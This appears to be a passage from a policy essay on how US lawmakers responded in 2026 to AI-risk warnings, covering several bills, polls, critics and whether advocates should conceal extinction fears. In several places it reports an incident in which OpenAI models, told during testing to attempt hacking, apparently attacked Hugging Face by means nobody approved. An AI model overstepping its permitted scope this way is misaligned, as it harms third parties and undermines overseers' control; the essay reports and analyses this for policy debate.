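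Drafters can name the danger they fear and still write a bill that does not cover it. Lieu and Moran wrote their bill in response to the Hugging Face incident, but the bill might not have covered that incident. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and the intrusion involved an unreleased model.

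Sanders and Casar had trouble defining what they wanted to ban. Their early summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. An opponent could say that the best existing models already do this. Their announcement of the bill described a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban also covers any system that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. No regulator could test for that ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from safer experiments.

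Even these sponsors used comparisons that legislators already accept. The prison terms they proposed resemble those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar called superintelligence "an AI superweapon" and his bill "a baseline national security issue". He used these comparisons to explain loss of control openly. An advocate can state a danger directly in terms a legislator knows.

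### What persuaded lawmakers

Casar seems to have accepted the argument before the resignation made it famous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, says *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, persuaded him. In public, Casar relies more on what the companies have said. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports his argument that if Altman and Amodei sign statements comparing AI to nuclear weapons, the government should have an agency to match. A listener can accept that argument without following the technical case for the danger.

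Soares had struggled to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington to meet one representative after Coxon resigned, about six came in to ask questions such as how much time was left. Mowshowitz's newsletter also reproduces an observer's account of a Senate hearing on rogue AI, where senators of both parties knew the details of the Hugging Face incident. One asked whether Congress should simply outlaw AI systems that build better versions of themselves. The observer shared the advocates' fears and had reason to welcome what he heard, but the senators' questions suggest they had studied the subject.

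Plain warnings put some people off. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same member supported a special committee on AI, partly to save staff the work of learning about the subject. Lawmakers who reject a warning may still support a practical step that the warning has put on the agenda.

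### What the polls measured

Support for regulation was high before the incident. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development, which left little room for support to grow. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Casar cited a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% backed an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed one. These polls asked different questions, so they can't show how far opinion moved.

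The Democratic pollster David Shor reported that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in a single week of September as in the whole previous year. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. In the same polling, 64% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many voters apparently took the danger seriously but cared more about other problems.

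Lau and colleagues report that in November, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill would count the same as one who feared extinction.

### How much the warnings achieved

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill almost seven weeks before Coxon resigned, and Sanders and Casar had announced theirs by then, so his post did not prompt either bill. Lieu and Moran were responding to the incident, which Sanders's office also cited. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June, before OpenAI had disclosed anything.

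Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns similar to Coxon's, and Amodei had warned of the dangers before, but neither set off a comparable rush in Congress. The incident probably made Coxon easier to believe. His post may then have reached members who had paid little attention to a technical report about hacking. But company leaders endorsed a slowdown within days, and an election was two months away, so it is hard to isolate the effect of his warning.

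No federal law followed. On 4 December WPXI reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. The September accord was voluntary, but the White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The executive branch had therefore begun to press for some of what the bills would require.

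The open argument may have had more effect on what legislators were willing to put in a bill. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require people to oversee AI systems that do AI research. Either power would be hard to justify as consumer protection or as a defence against spies. Sponsors who say they fear losing control of AI can propose measures that address that fear. The bill has a Republican co-sponsor. Most of its measures would still take 18 months to come into effect.

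Comparing Lieu's bill with Sanders's suggests that the parties disagree more about the remedy than about the danger. Both bills concern AI that people cannot stop. Moran could support a kill switch while saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", which he could hardly say in support of a ban.

### Hoax, hype and distraction

On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. When a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about extinction, he said he had none and worried instead about losing to China, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. In the Hindustan Times, Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI policy, called the push for regulation "naked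 political activism".

Some critics on the left also doubt the companies' motives. They use the term "criti-hype" for warnings that help AI companies by exaggerating AI's power. Leigh Phillips rejects that view in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), arguing that both the hype and the dangers are real.

The companies have something to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the leading developers are using safety to reassure investors and hold back smaller rivals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Coxon is a poor example of this, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He was probably sincere, but he could still be wrong.

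The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of danger than anyone's sincerity, but people disagree about what it showed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". He told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might treat a government standard as the most they need to do. Thierer is partly right about the incident, since OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced hacking. But it had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and a system that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody approved is close to what many safety researchers fear.

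Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction pushes aside existing harms, such as the use of AI in lethal weapons. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this worry in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Shoker could reply that her objection is about what governments and companies work on, and that a committee with limited time may have to choose between harms even if the public cares about both.

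Kokotajlo has almost the opposite worry, that the companies' statements will use up the public's willingness to act without leading to anything. Stating a danger openly doesn't commit a company to accepting a rule against it. Conrad Stosz, who once led the federal testing centre, noted that the companies were proposing to choose their own evaluators and not asking for more oversight from the centre.

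In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) object to the mood in Congress. They call "mass panic" the most hostile setting for sound public policy, and ask why Congress doesn't just use existing laws. Officials have started to do so. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. These laws can punish a company for what its models have done, and the threat may make others more careful. They are less useful against a first failure that nobody could reverse, and they generally don't require a developer to get permission before training a model.

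### Advocates who would start elsewhere

Some people who share the fear would not open with it. In Social Change Lab's British trial, extinction moved people to act less than any other harm tested, scoring 14 on an index where environmental damage scored 100. That is a serious warning for anyone building a mass campaign. But the trial took place before the Hugging Face incident, and it tested members of the public, whereas Soares was trying to persuade a few members of Congress who could ask him questions.

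Casar and Lori Trahan took different approaches at a Washington conference on the dangers of AI on 15 September. Casar called for a ban on systems "too powerful for humans to control" and won loud applause. Trahan presented the FRONTIER Act as one of "a long sequence of small correct decisions", according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. An audience that had come to hear about those dangers was always likely to prefer Casar. Unlike him, Trahan had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. But presenting the bill modestly had not settled how much regulation Obernolte would accept, and he did not formally join the new version after she strengthened it that autumn.

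Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House framework of March 2026, which includes protecting children and limiting electricity costs. But he adds that they may struggle to do this and still convince voters that a bill addresses all their concerns. Brad Carson, whose Anthropic-backed group supports AI regulation, sees room for compromise over whether bills should cover only existential risks or also children and liability, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*.

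### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Trump has said he supports kill switches, although he calls the danger of extinction a hoax. Casar, who fears extinction, could vote for them too. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that people often agree on a rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because she thinks people have duties to nature, while another hopes that it will yield a medicine. They can pass the law together without resolving that disagreement.

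Sunstein thought such agreements helped people with different beliefs live together and show each other respect. They do not require deception. Someone who wants a species protected because it might yield a medicine can learn that her ally believes in duties to nature and still want it protected.

Concealment differs from ordinary emphasis because it works only while supporters don't know the advocate's reason. An advocate can conceal her reason without lying, as Wilberforce may have done by keeping silent about full abolition in 1806. But a campaigner who talks to a farming committee about farms has hidden nothing if she would answer truthfully when a member asked what else she wanted.

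Someone could defend concealment by arguing that legislators vote on a bill's text, and a bill that protects children does so whatever its sponsor privately fears. An advocate who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may also consider a little deception a minor wrong compared with that risk.

But legislators also vote on what they expect to happen next. A sponsor who hides her main reason deprives them of information that would help them predict how she will want officials to use a new power and which amendments she will propose next year. Anyone who is alarmed enough can also make the argument from high stakes, including people who are wrong, and an advocate who hides her reason loses a chance to be corrected.

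### What discovery would cost

Hiding an aim can also hurt later bills if somebody discovers it. Suppose an advocate expects to need five laws over ten years. If she argues openly, each bill has a 30% chance of passing, so she can expect 1.5 to pass. If she conceals her reason, the chance rises to 40%, but after each bill there is a 25% chance that somebody exposes her. Once that happens, nobody trusts her, and each remaining bill has only a 15% chance. Overall, she can expect about 1.5 bills to pass, the same as if she had argued openly. If the risk of exposure is one in three, she can expect only 1.4.

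These invented numbers show why people who think a single law will be enough are tempted to conceal the danger. For one bill, a 40% chance is better than 30%. But AI keeps changing, so advocates of frontier rules will probably have to return to the legislature many times.

A hidden motive is also likely to come out. Leicht noted that an aide can easily look up an expert's record, and many advocates have published their fears of extinction for years. Opponents are already looking for hidden ties. David Sacks, a White House adviser, and Ted Cruz shared posts that questioned Coxon's independence. If someone proved that a group had secretly used a child-safety bill to slow AI research, parents who had campaigned for the bill in good faith would also lose credibility.

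Openness can also reduce trust, as it did with the senior Democrat who dismissed Coxon. But that member knew what Coxon believed and could still support a committee on AI. Someone who discovers they were deceived may have less reason to cooperate on anything.

### A test for advocates

An advocate can check whether she is relying on concealment by asking whether the bill's supporters would still back it if they knew her main reason. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in 1795. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person taking it could not openly admit the principle behind it.

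Suppose a father supports a limit on how long children may talk to chatbots, then learns that one of its sponsors mainly fears losing control of AI. He probably won't mind, because the limit still does what he wanted. But if the sponsor had added an obscure clause restricting the training of frontier models, he might feel used, and she should have explained it to him before asking for his help.

A security bill is a harder case. Suppose a senator votes to have officials test models for their usefulness to terrorists, and then learns that an advocate hopes the same office will one day enforce a pause on AI development. He may withdraw his support because the office now looks dangerous to him. That objection concerns what the law might do, so the advocate owes him the information. But he might also withdraw because he dislikes the advocate's allies, even if he has no objection to her reason.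 An advocate applying the test can't tell in advance which reaction he will have, and if she expects the second, she may be tempted to excuse herself from disclosing anything.

The question also applies to companies. A large developer might support compulsory audits mainly because small competitors can't afford them. Legislators who knew this and wanted safer models might still vote for the audits, but they would probably add help for small firms. A legislator can ask advocates and companies at a hearing what they most want the bill to prevent and what they plan to ask for next, without waiting for them to test themselves.
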